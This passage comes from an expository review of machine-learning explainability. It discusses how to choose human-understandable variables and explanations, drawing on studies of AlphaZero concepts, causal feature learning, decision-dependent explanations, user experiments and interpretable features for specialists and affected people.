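All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreated it. This seemed to lose time, but the advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations.

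The evidence is suggestive but limited. The study had no comparison group that practised on other positions, and the puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. The players may also have learned a general habit, such as caring less about lost pieces, instead of particular concepts. Some results may understate what they learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The teaching also failed in some cases. For one concept about accepting a loss of material in return for space, a grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards.

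The new concepts were also partly familiar. Schut and colleagues found links between the bishop concept and known ones such as space and recapturing pieces. They suggest that AlphaZero's advantage may come less from unknown ideas than from when it applies known ones, since human players learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early. If so, "provoke a weakness before continuing your plan" would describe some of the bishop concept in ordinary chess language but would not tell a player when to do it.

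### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently, even when their concepts appear to be the same.
2. Understanding a machine therefore requires communication between two sets of concepts.
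3. People usually deal with a useful idea that is tedious to describe by coining a word for it.
4. Researchers should therefore coin words for machine concepts, and teach machines words for precise human ones.

The first premise matters most. A variable with a familiar name can differ from the human concept of that name, as the "waterbird" variable did. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, to remind readers that it may differ from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has yet studied.

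They also think that language selects a useful degree of abstraction. People would rarely use a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys little. "Doomscroll" survived because it is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful. This resembles proportionality, but the standard is how often people need the word rather than how a single effect depends on its cause.

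Hewitt and colleagues accept that longer descriptions in existing words may be able to express any new idea, but they argue that new words are still useful because a short word is easier to combine with others. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" because they don't have to describe a house each time. Similarly, someone who had learned "redow", the word for red or yellow, as a single term would find an explanation that cites it shorter, although the pigeon's behaviour would be the same.

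Others expect the gap to close as models grow and get better at using human language. Hewitt and colleagues answer that it may widen once machines surpass people, as AlphaZero did in chess. They also point to adversarial examples, inputs in which a tiny, apparently meaningless change produces a very different output for reasons that no ordinary concept explains. A third group would prefer a complete map of a network's internal calculations. Hewitt and colleagues compare this with the worm *C. elegans*, whose nerve connections scientists have fully mapped without coming to understand the animal.

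One demonstration added new words to a language model by training only the lists of numbers that represent those words. One word stands for a human idea of how long an answer should be, and another for variety among answers. Using these words in a request made the model follow the length constraint or give more varied answers. A third word, good_M, stands for the model's own standard of a good answer.

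The words for length and variety show that people can teach a machine a word. Teaching people a machine's concept matters more for explanations and is harder. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion scored high for "blorb" can refer to the concept but can't yet look for it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming something is not the same as understanding it. She would have to study examples until she could recognise blorb in new lesions and predict what the model would do if it were absent, as the grandmasters did without having a word for what they learned.

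### Whether training can extend intuition

What counts as intuitive depends on what a person has learned, including in Lipton's definition of decomposability. Dermatologists, for example, had to learn the concept of an irregular pigment network after someone introduced the term. There is no obvious reason why a concept from a neural network could not become familiar in the same way.

There are limits to what people can learn from a model. Hewitt and colleagues and Schut and colleagues both cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best just beyond what they can already do alone. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players partly for this reason, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same positions. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating more moves than a person can, which people can't be taught to do. Other variables may be unlearnable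 because people can't perceive a pattern in them, and the tiny changes in adversarial examples may be among these.

Even a learnable concept takes work to learn. The grandmasters studied dozens of difficult positions and still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. A specialist who will use a model for years might accept such training, but a patient who reads one explanation will not, so the concepts she already has are effectively fixed.

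Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea is sound in chess than in medicine. A player can test a surprising move against a strong program, but a dermatologist who learned a new sign of melanoma from a network would need biopsies to find out whether the sign indicates cancer or only reflects the clinic's camera.

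## How a decision determines which distinctions matter

A dermatologist who treats scarlet and crimson lesions the same way would waste her effort learning to tell them apart. Several researchers therefore argue that the right level of detail for a variable depends on the choice its user faces. On this view, one can merge two values if confusing them would never lead the user to a worse choice. Under proportionality, whether to merge them depends only on whether they have the same effect, so the result is the same for every user.

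### Merging values that have the same effect

Causal feature learning is a method for finding coarse variables in detailed measurements. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, describes how a program could start from maps of wind speed and arrive at categories such as "westerly winds". The method merges two values of a cause, c₁ and c₂, if they make every outcome e equally probable:

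P(e | do(c₁)) = P(e | do(c₂)) for every e.

Here do(c₁) stands for an intervention that sets the cause to c₁. The method also merges two outcomes if every value of the cause makes them equally probable.

Chalupka illustrates this with an imaginary study of colour and the electrical conductance of people's skin. Red surroundings raise conductance. A warm climate also raises it, and warm places contain more warm colours, so some colours would be associated with high conductance even if they had no effect on it. Researchers who only observe people would find four ranges of hue, each 90 degrees wide, within which the probabilities stay constant. They can then run one experiment per range instead of one per hue, and they find that conductance is affected only by whether the hue is red. This relies on a theorem that, apart from extremely unlikely coincidences, values with the same probabilities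 in observational data also have the same effect.

Chalupka holds that no single set of variables is the correct one for describing the world. An insect, for example, may need to group what it sees by edges and motion, while a person groups it by faces and objects. In the method itself, though, the grouping depends on the outcome the researcher chooses to study. Someone interested in sea temperature may group winds differently from someone interested in average US income. But two people who study sea temperature will get the same groups, whatever they plan to do with them.

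### Marlboro, other brands and not smoking

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that this leads to groups nobody would want. They give invented probabilities of dying at different ages:

| | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.250 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.250 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
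| Not smoking | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The first two rows differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, but causal feature learning still keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because the rows are not identical. The first and last columns are identical, so it merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later.

The first problem is less serious in practice, because the program groups values with similar estimated effects and might well merge the brands. This grouping does not help with the second problem, because the probabilities of an early and a very late death are exactly equal in every row. The only reason to distinguish them is that people care which one happens.

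Kinney and Watson therefore add the user's preferences. The next table gives the value, or utility, that one imaginary person attaches to each combination of habit and age at death. She enjoys smoking, especially Marlboro, but cares much more about a long life.

| | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 | 1,772 |
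| Other brands | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 | 1,729 |
| Not smoking | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1,947 |

Expected utility is the average of a row's utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For Marlboro, it is

0.026 × (−950) + 0.25 × 1,100 + 0.698 × 2,100 + 0.026 × 2,150 = 1,772.

The pragmatic version of the method merges two values of the cause if both are best choices or neither is. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, so smoking Marlboros and smoking other brands merge into "smoking". This version merges two outcomes only if the person values them equally whatever she smokes, so early and late deaths remain separate.

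Kinney and Watson tried both methods on 10,000 simulated cases, with four values of the cause and four outcomes. The original method merged the two values that had the same effects. The pragmatic method merged the two values with an expected utility of 2.25 and kept them separate from the other two, which had expected utilities of 4.50 and 7.50. Each program found the groups its definition implied, so the test shows that the programs work, but not that the pragmatic groups help anyone decide.

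They also used 13,140 pairs of maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including the westerly winds that precede El Niño, a periodic warming of the sea. For the pragmatic version, Kinney and Watson invented a person who strongly wants the sea to be close to 26°C. They asked the program for four patterns again, but the only clearly distinct one was an extreme form of the westerly winds. They interpret this to mean that the person wants to avoid El Niño and cares little about other weather. That is plausible, but nobody can choose the wind, so the example concerns what she would want to know rather than what she should do.

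### When "best" and "not best" are too little

Kinney and Watson argue that all scientific discovery serves some goal, in reply to the objection that the pragmatic method makes the problem trivial because a program given someone's interests merely repeats them back to her. Their reply is a good reason to consider the user's goals, but their method goes much further, because it replaces the original cause, however many values it had, with a pragmatic cause that has at most two, "best" and "not best".

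This does not work for a user whose options change. If the smoker finds that she cannot quit, Marlboro becomes her best choice, at 1,772 against 1,729, but her variable no longer distinguishes it from other brands.

It also fails a user whose values change. If she came to enjoy Marlboro enough to add 200 points at any age, its expected utility would rise to 1,972 and it would become the best choice. The method would then merge other brands with not smoking, since neither is best. If the shop had no Marlboro, she would need to know that not smoking (1,947) is much better than another brand (1,729), but she couldn't learn this from the variable. A doctor couldn't reuse the variable for the next patient either. "Not the best choice for you" is closer to a recommendation than to an explanation, because it doesn't indicate what would happen if the patient chose differently.

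The program that Kinney and Watson tested avoids some of this because it carries out only the first stage of the method. It groups options by expected utility without identifying the best, so the simulation ended with three groups of causes rather than two. If it sorted the three smoking habits into two groups, it would put the habits with expected utilities of 1,772 and 1,729 together and leave the one with 1,947 on its own. With more options and more groups, a user who lost her first choice could turn to the next group. The groups would still depend on her values, so a developer would have to recompute them for a user with different values.

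### Choosing an explanation for a listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, keep the causes as they are and let the listener's decision determine which of them to mention. They start from Woodward's idea that an explanation gives information about what would have happened otherwise, and treat giving one as a conversation in three steps:

1. The listener takes the explanation literally and rules out every possibility in which the cited cause did not contribute to the outcome.
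2. The speaker predicts what he would then do, and chooses the explanation that would bring him the best result, minus a cost for long or obscure wording.
3. The listener considers why she chose this explanation over the others, and revises his beliefs again.

An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the listener's decision:

goodness = expected reward with the explanation − expected reward without it.

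In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why. Such a fire requires both thatch and drought, but he doesn't know whether it requires only thatch, only drought, both, or either one. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are equally informative, since each rules out one of these four possibilities. But he is deciding whether to replace his roof, and only the first answer tells him that thatch matters.

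The model allows for people who usually but not always choose the better option. Suppose that replacing the roof is worth 0, and keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. At one setting of the model, a neighbour who takes explanations literally would replace his roof 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch, 58% after hearing about the drought, and 62% with no explanation. A neighbour who always chose the better option would replace it in all three cases, so neither explanation would help him with this decision. This standard may seem too strict, since he would still have learned something about fires. Harding and colleagues point out that a listener's goals can also be abstract, such as being able to influence similar events in future.

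### Red, scarlet, or scarlet or blue

Harding and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at a scarlet target because it is red. The listener wants to demonstrate the pigeon's skill and must decide which targets to buy. He knows the pigeon pecks at scarlet, but not whether it also pecks at crimson or blue. He gets 1 point if he buys exactly the colours the pigeon pecks at, and 0 otherwise.

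| Explanation | What it could mean, taken literally | What the listener concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Because it is scarlet" | The pigeon pecks at scarlet and perhaps other colours | Scarlet only |
| "Because it is red" | Scarlet and crimson, or all three | Scarlet and crimson |
| "Because it is scarlet or blue" | Scarlet and blue, or all three | Scarlet and blue |
| "Because it is coloured" | All three | All three |

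The last column follows from the third step. If the pigeon pecked at all three colours, a helpful speaker would say "coloured", so a listener who hears "red" can rule out that possibility. Without an explanation, he would have to guess among four purchases and expect 0.25 points. "Red" raises this to 1, so its goodness is 0.75. "Scarlet" and "scarlet or blue" both lead him to buy the wrong targets, so each has a goodness of −0.25, which is worse than no explanation.

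"Red" is the best explanation because of the purchase he has to make. If the only shop sold nothing but scarlet targets, no explanation could change what he bought, so all four would be equally good for that decision. If the pigeon instead pecked at scarlet and blue but not crimson, "scarlet or blue" would be the best explanation, unless it was too cumbersome. A speaker who found it too long might just say "scarlet", so a listener who heard "scarlet" could no longer rule out blue. Lemeire and Buijsman would reject a variable like "scarlet or blue" because it splits into two separate tests. Harding and colleagues treat its length as a drawback that may be worth accepting.

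Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. In that case, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener plays a "manipulation game", in which he picks one cause to change and scores a point whenever this would alter the outcome. Say that there is a drought in 80% of summers and that 10% of houses have thatched roofs. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference in 80% of cases and changing the weather in only 10%, so the speaker should cite the thatch. If either is enough, changing the roof matters only in the 20% of summers without drought, while changing the weather matters for the 90% of houses without thatch, so the speaker should cite the drought. Experiments have found the same pattern in people, who tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the usual one when either is enough.

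The account rests on assumptions that may not hold when someone explains a machine-learning model. The speaker must know exactly how the outcome came about and want only to help. The listener must already know which variables exist and be uncertain only about how they are related, which is not true of a patient who has never heard of a pigment network. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable that is new to the listener.

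### How people trade detail against brevity

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, tested whether people's preferences depend on decisions in this way. They ran six experiments with more than 2,300 people in total. The experiments directly measured how much detail people want in a statement about causes, though none involved a machine-learning model.

In the first experiment, 450 people read about a fictional mushroom, rock or insect. The three stories had the same structure, and the results below combine them. In the insect story, the larvae of the Bricofly may develop blue wings. Almost none did in a cold tank. In a warm tank, 70% did if the air was dry, and 70%, 85% or 98% did if it was humid, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated how good it would be to include each of several claims in a summary. The short claim was that a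 warm tank causes blue wings, and the most favourable detailed claim was that a warm, humid tank does.

Kinney and Lombrozo measure what the short claim leaves out by calculating how much information, in bits, the full condition of the tank provides about the wings, then subtracting how much the temperature alone provides. When 85% of larvae in warm, humid tanks develop blue wings, the full condition provides 0.55 bits and the temperature 0.54, so the loss is about 0.01 bits. If humidity has no effect, no information is lost. The second experiment repeated the first with 483 people and a lower rate of blue wings in warm, dry tanks.

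| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | In warm, dry tanks | Information lost (bits) | People who rated the short claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

The short claim got the higher average rating when it lost nothing, and its advantage disappeared as the loss grew. But the preference for brevity is weak. Even when humidity made no difference, fewer than four in ten people rated the short claim above the detailed one.

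People might instead have been responding to contrast, the difference between the probability of blue wings with the cited cause and without it. A third experiment, with 458 people, separated the two explanations. Changing the information loss affected people's preference for the short claim, but changing the contrast while the information loss stayed at zero had no detectable effect.

### The same information with different stakes

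The fourth experiment introduced a decision. Participants imagined either choosing training programmes for new employees or stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines, two tasks with the same structure. In the pharmacy version, Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and both types of another ingredient, Psylo, helped 1%. Some participants had to stock every medicine that helped at least 50% of patients, and others every medicine that helped at least 80%.

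Suppose a pharmacist gets one point for each medicine she handles correctly. With the 50% threshold, she should stock both types of Reptol, so knowing only the ingredient is enough to get all four medicines right. With the 80% threshold, she should stock only Type-1. If she knows only the ingredient, she will then get both Psylo medicines right but one of the two Reptol medicines wrong, losing an average of a quarter of a point per medicine. Kinney and Lombrozo call this loss the value of lost information. It changes with the threshold, although the number of bits lost stays the same.

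The ratings depended on whether the lost information mattered to the decision. With the 50% threshold, people rated the short claim (such as "Reptol") and the detailed one (such as "Type-1 Reptol") about equally, however much information the short claim lost. With the 80% threshold, they clearly preferred the detailed claim, and more strongly when the loss was larger. The analysis covers 372 people across both versions, after Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 others who failed comprehension questions. So many exclusions would normally be worrying, but they report a similar pattern with everyone included.

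In the fifth experiment, 400 people did one of the same two tasks and then described in their own words what they had learned. They distinguished subtypes, such as the two types of Reptol, more often when the difference affected what they should choose. When it didn't, they more often wrote that the subtype made no difference, for example that Reptol works whichever type it is. Plain statements, such as that Reptol reduces headaches, did not become significantly more common, so some people may have learned to ignore the distinction more than they shortened their account of the data.

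In the last experiment, a role-playing game, 202 people could buy one of two note cards about healing mushrooms and flowers. The short card read "Mushrooms are stronger than flowers" and cost 100 gold coins. The detailed card ranked all five remedies and cost either 100 or 120. When the prices were equal, a large majority bought the detailed card. When the detailed card cost 20 coins more, many bought the short one, especially if the mushrooms were nearly equal in strength (80, 81 and 82 points, compared with 63, 81 and 99 in the other group). Another version of the experiment confirmed the effect of price but not the effect of the remedies' strengths, so the latter effect is less certain.

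These experiments mostly concern general claims, such as "Reptol reduces headaches". Kinney and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which people explaining a single event preferred concrete details even when the details did not help predict it. Someone who asks why a model gave her own mole a high score may therefore want more detail than her decision requires.

Kinney and Lombrozo also prove that the value of lost information equals the number of bits lost if a user only wants to predict the outcome and her score depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A developer who knows nothing about her users' decisions could therefore use lost bits as a default, but this assumes that every user only wants to predict the outcome.

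### Whether different users can share the same variables

If every decision required its own variables, a developer would have to write a new explanation for each user. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope of avoiding this, because it holds in part that many different agents will learn to reason with the same concepts (*Natural Abstraction*, 2023). The post tests a simple version, in which someone must compress her observations into a limited number of messages before choosing an action. It examines when people with different goals would want to keep the same information.

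A 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell gives a way to rank sources of information. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states that one source is at least as good as another for every decision maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that it can be produced from the first alone, perhaps with added noise. Anyone who knows a target's exact shade can work out whether it is red, so knowing the shade is at least as useful to everyone as knowing only whether the target is red.

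Agreement of this kind is little help to someone choosing an explanation. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) calls it a strong requirement that all agents prefer the same source. When they do agree, they prefer the more detailed source, and the setting leaves out the time spent reading, so the best description of a photograph would be a complete list of its pixel values.

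Without further assumptions, the results in *Natural Abstraction* mostly favour the view that variables depend on decisions. For any way of sorting situations into groups, there is some user for whom it is the best grouping with that many groups. Even "red or yellow" would be ideal for someone who has to put red and yellow targets in one box and all others in another. If two groupings have the same number of groups, neither is better for everyone.

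One user's best variable can also change completely when it is allowed one more value. In an invented example, there are 12 equally common kinds of lesion, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. A user earns 10 points for naming the colour correctly or 11 for naming the shape. If her variable can have three values, colour is best because it earns 10 points every time. With shape, she could name only three of the four correctly, for an average of 8.25. If her variable can have four values, shape is best because it earns 11 points every time, but it gives her no information about colour. So a developer cannot assume that a more detailed explanation will keep the distinctions in a brief one and add to them.

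Users can agree more easily on which distinctions matter when they care about the same part of the world. Suppose a surgeon, a patient and an insurer care about a photograph only for what it reveals about a disease. If each possible diagnosis is as likely given one photograph as given another, all three can treat the two photographs as the same, even though their decisions and values differ. *Natural Abstraction* connects this to the Gooder Regulator theorem, according to which the smallest summary that serves all such users is essentially the probability of each diagnosis given the photograph. These probabilities contain far less information than the pixels.

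The example supports shared outputs more directly than shared explanations, because a good classifier already provides a list of probabilities. The assumption that only the diagnosis matters leaves out a doctor who doubts the classifier and also wants to know what its score depended on. It also leaves out a developer, who may care about the lighting even though it has nothing to do with the disease.

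*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a weaker claim, by analogy with sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors. Minds may arrive at the same concepts when they learn in similar surroundings under similar pressures, but they could stop agreeing if those conditions changed. On this view, dermatologists in different clinics could share a set of variables because they see similar patients and choose among similar treatments. If one clinic adopted a drug that worked only on scarlet lesions, its doctors would need to distinguish those lesions from others, a distinction that doctors elsewhere could still ignore.

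## What different audiences need from the variables

Even if dermatologists in different clinics can share a set of variables, they have less in common with the developer who maintains their classifier or the patients whose moles it scores. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) grouped readers of explanations by what they are trying to do and listed properties each group may need features to have. They drew on five projects in which they built models or explanation tools for specialists with no background in machine learning. In all five, confusion about the features was a major obstacle.

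### Five roles and ten properties

The five roles are:

- Developers, who build, test and deploy models and mainly want them to perform well.
- Theorists, who want to understand and improve learning algorithms in general.
- Ethicists, who examine whether a model is fair, accountable and transparent. They may be computer scientists, social scientists or policymakers.
- Decision makers, who use outputs and explanations in their own work, usually without expertise in machine learning.
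- Affected people, who live with the result but don't use the model. They often know little about the field either.

Zytek's doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025), replaced the ethicists with "bridges", people who know enough about both machine learning and the field to connect developers with decision makers. At an energy company, for example, analysts select and summarize a model's outputs before the wind turbine engineers see them. The new role describes how organizations work, but removing the ethicists leaves nobody whose main job is to look for unfairness.

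The table lists the ten properties, mostly with examples from Zytek and colleagues. Ethicists may need the properties in any row, depending on their expertise and purpose.

| Property | What it requires | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A correlation with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Developers, theorists |
| Model-compatible | A format the model accepts | "Colour is blue: true", for a model that can't process colour names | Developers, theorists |
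| Model-ready | The exact form used in training | Horsepower on a standardized scale | Developers, theorists |
| Readable | No unfamiliar codes | "Mother is missing date of birth", not M_miss_DOB | Decision makers, affected people |
| Human-worded | The wording readers would use themselves | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: false" | Decision makers, affected people |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity people can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity | Decision makers, affected people |
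| Meaningful | A believable connection with the outcome | Horsepower again, but not a car's colour | Everyone |
| Abstract concept | Several features combined under a familiar term | "Participation" in a course | Everyone |
| Trackable | A link to the raw data | Average heart rate next to the original recording | Everyone |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | "Latest grade minus average grade", but not "test grade over time" | Everyone |

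A human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable feature is always trackable. Here "simulatable" describes a single feature, whereas Lipton uses it for a whole model. A predictive feature is not always meaningful. If fast cars tended to have similar colours, colour would predict speed, but drivers would rightly doubt an explanation based on it.

Zytek and colleagues deliberately left out some properties, including whether a feature causes the outcome and whether a person can change the feature. Someone who has been refused a bank loan may care more about these properties than about any in the table.

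### What specialists asked for

The child welfare project involved social workers in a Colorado county, who spend five to ten minutes deciding whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. A linear model with over 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. People had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary English, so the model came close to passing Lipton's test of decomposability. Even so, most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

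Some of the screeners' trouble came from wording. Many models can't process categories, so developers replace a category with a yes-or-no column for each of its values, a step called one-hot encoding. Screeners therefore had to interpret statements such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", when they would have preferred to read the child's actual role. *Sibyl* (2021), the original report on this project, describes a similar problem with the phrase "positive contribution". Developers use it to mean that a feature raised the score, but a higher risk score is bad news to a screener. The researchers used "risk factor" and "protective factor" instead.

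Better wording does not always help. One screener saw that two missing dates of birth for the parents had lowered a child's risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". She understood the feature but saw no reason for it to reduce the risk.

Age caused a different kind of confusion, because the model had one column for the child's age in years and others for age groups. On a page for trying out changes, users could change the age and leave the group as it was, so the model would score a combination that no child could have. This breaks Woodward's requirement that one can change a variable whatever values the others have. The researchers merged the overlapping columns and added up their contributions. Screeners often relied on the age groups, which followed stages of development such as infant, toddler and teenager. Zytek and colleagues contrast these with statistical groups, such as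 equal bands of a mountain's height, one of which runs from 2,525 to 3,192 metres. A forester would find "foothills" and "subalpine" more useful.

In online education, people who design and teach courses wanted variables more abstract than the raw features, which counted things like discussion posts and hours of video. Concepts such as "participation", which could combine hours of video with homework attempts, or "achievement", which could combine test and homework grades, were more useful to them. They also needed to know which features went into each concept.

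Security analysts wanted less abstraction. Some malicious programs contact their creator through domain names that both sides generate with the same hidden rule. A model for detecting infected computers used summaries of their activity, such as the number of failed domain lookups and the randomness of the names requested. But analysts have to check the specific names to confirm an attack, so the relevant lines of the raw log were more useful to them.

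Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, had a similar complaint about a tool that predicted complications after heart surgery. Its features included averages of vital signs, and the clinicians wanted to see the original recordings.

In the last project, six satellite experts used a tool that flagged unusual sensor readings. A program had replaced missing readings with estimates, a step called imputation, but the display did not distinguish the estimates from real measurements. The experts asked the researchers to mark the estimates.

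### When less abstraction is better

These requests are evidence against the assumption that people without training in machine learning always want simpler, more general variables. In an invented example, one patient has heart rates of 80, 80, 80 and 80, and another has 60, 60, 60 and 140. Both average 80, so the average hides the sudden jump in the second patient's recording. Anyone with the recording can work out the average, so by Blackwell's standard the recording is at least as useful for every decision. But a recording takes time to read, and although an experienced clinician can read one quickly, most patients can't read one at all.

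However, the recording doesn't explain the model's output. If the model receives only the average, both patients get the same score. A clinician who sees the jump to 140 next to a high score may wrongly conclude that the model detected it. Zytek and colleagues suggest displaying the raw data alongside the feature, so that she can compare what the model used with what she knows.

The five projects provide better evidence of what specialists ask for than of what helps them. Members of the same research group worked on all five and relied heavily on interviews and feedback. They did not report whether security analysts caught more attacks with the logs, or whether clinicians made better predictions with the recordings.

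Broniatowski (2021) appears to disagree with them. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), he argues that experts prefer to rely on meaningful interpretations. He draws on fuzzy-trace theory, in which people form two mental representations at the same time. The verbatim representation keeps the details, such as the probability of each amount of rain in each hour. The gist keeps only the distinction that matters, such as "essentially no chance of rain" or "some chance of rain". Like Kinney and Watson's groups based on expected utility, the gist depends on what a person values, but people arrive at it through background knowledge rather than calculation.

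Broniatowski therefore recommends that a system meant for decisions provide no more detail than the decision requires. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, a mechanic may want to know that the car detected an irregular flow of fuel, but the driver only needs to know that she should take the car to a mechanic.

An expert can base a decision on the gist and still want the raw data, because she may not trust someone else's summary. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a person without technical training reads a forecast, concludes that it won't rain and goes to the beach. A meteorologist who also knows data science examines the model's coefficients, recognizes an approaching cold front and makes other plans. Her gist is just as simple ("it may well rain"), but she needed the details to reach it. The security analysts may also have needed the details to reach theirs. A teacher, however,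 can use "participation" as a gist without having to work it out from the details.

An average heart rate is shorter than the recording but is a poor gist of it. The average is as exact as the readings it replaces, and it leaves out the jump a clinician would care about. Broniatowski also reports that people differ systematically in how much detail they prefer, partly because of personality and skill. A developer therefore can't determine the right level of detail from a job title alone.

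### What understandable features cost

Developers may still worry that familiar features will make a model less accurate, and there is little evidence on this. In MIT News' *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zytek says her team retrained the child welfare model using only features that met their definitions and the drop in performance was "almost negligible", though the article gives no figure. In her thesis, however, she writes that such features sometimes reduce performance significantly. The effect probably depends on the data. Tables that people designed for their own use already consist mostly of familiar quantities, unlike photographs, and the bottleneck models of De Santis and colleagues lost some accuracy on images. Banning features that seem meaningless would also prevent a model from revealing real connections that nobody had suspected.

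The idea of an interpretable feature was itself poorly defined. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mentioned machine learning and "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase, and found 106. Of these, 47 used the phrase without elaborating on it. Forty-nine, including some of those 47, claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of the 49 gave a concrete definition. Seven of the 106 defined interpretable features as those that people had chosen or made, or features similar to those. The child welfare features would have met this definition. Only one paper measured interpretability in a user study, by asking 35 people to calculate features from their formulas. The search would have missed papers that discuss the same problem in terms of "concepts", so its results reflect work on tabular data more than work on images.

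Zytek's thesis describes her software, Pyreal, which translates a model's explanations without retraining the model. It can start from SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features. The features' shares can be added together, so if "near the bay: true" adds $8,000 to a predicted house price and "inland: false" adds $3,000, Pyreal can report that "ocean proximity: near the bay" adds $11,000. It can also replace a standardized income of 1.23 with $34,231, and a latitude and longitude with the name of a neighbourhood.

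In one study, 20 people compared translated and untranslated versions of ten explanations. The 12 participants with little experience of data or machine learning found the translated version more useful in 92% of comparisons (110 of 120). The other eight preferred it in 76% (61 of 80). In an earlier study with 94 participants, one real estate expert asked whether a value of −0.62 bedrooms meant that the home had less than one room. Both studies measured what people found useful, not whether they made better decisions. Participants in the first study sometimes gave an explanation a low rating because they disagreed with the model's reasoning, which suggests that they had understood it.

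Translating explanations by hand takes skill. Ten experienced developers needed an average of 4.9 hours to produce translated explanations for three datasets, and eight of them made mistakes that significantly changed the result. With Pyreal, 17 less experienced programmers took an average of 24 minutes, and only one made mistakes. The comparison favours Pyreal because that group also received sample code that needed few changes, but the first group's errors are still worrying because most of those developers produced explanations that looked reasonable but were wrong.

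Zytek also argues that accurate information about the world may be more useful to decision makers than a faithful description of the model. The screeners mostly wanted to know about the child, and they used the score to check whether they had missed anything. This approach is reasonable for a screener looking for overlooked facts, but one who must decide whether to overrule a score also needs to know what produced it.

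### Reasons that affected people can use

People affected by a decision often want to know what to do next, and a familiar feature may not make that clear. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a change in a feature may not correspond to any action. Their example is a loan that depends on income and time in the current job.

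With invented numbers, suppose a bank calculates

score = income in thousands of dollars + 10 × years in current job,

and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns $45,000 and has been in her job for a year, so she scores 55. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income, or with six more months in her job. The table shows what happens if she acts.

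| Action | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | 1 | 55 | Refused |
| Work longer hours for $5,000 more | $50,000 | 1 | 60 | Approved |
| Take a new job for $5,000 more | $50,000 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
| Take a new job for $10,000 more | $55,000 | 0 | 55 | Refused |
| Get a $3,000 raise after three months | $48,000 | 1.25 | 60.5 | Approved |
| Wait six months | $45,000 | 1.5 | 60 | Approved |

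If she takes a job that pays $5,000 more, she will have followed the explanation exactly but lowered her score. The explanation correctly describes the effect of changing only her income, but changing jobs also resets her time in the job. A smaller raise would have been enough if she had stayed. Waiting is the easiest option unless she needs the money now, but it works only if the bank still uses the same model in six months.

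*Sibyl* reports that child welfare screeners saw the same danger. They had been interested in explanations of what could change to reduce a child's risk, but the model had not learned what causes that risk. When they saw the page for trying out changes, they worried that people would take the results as advice.

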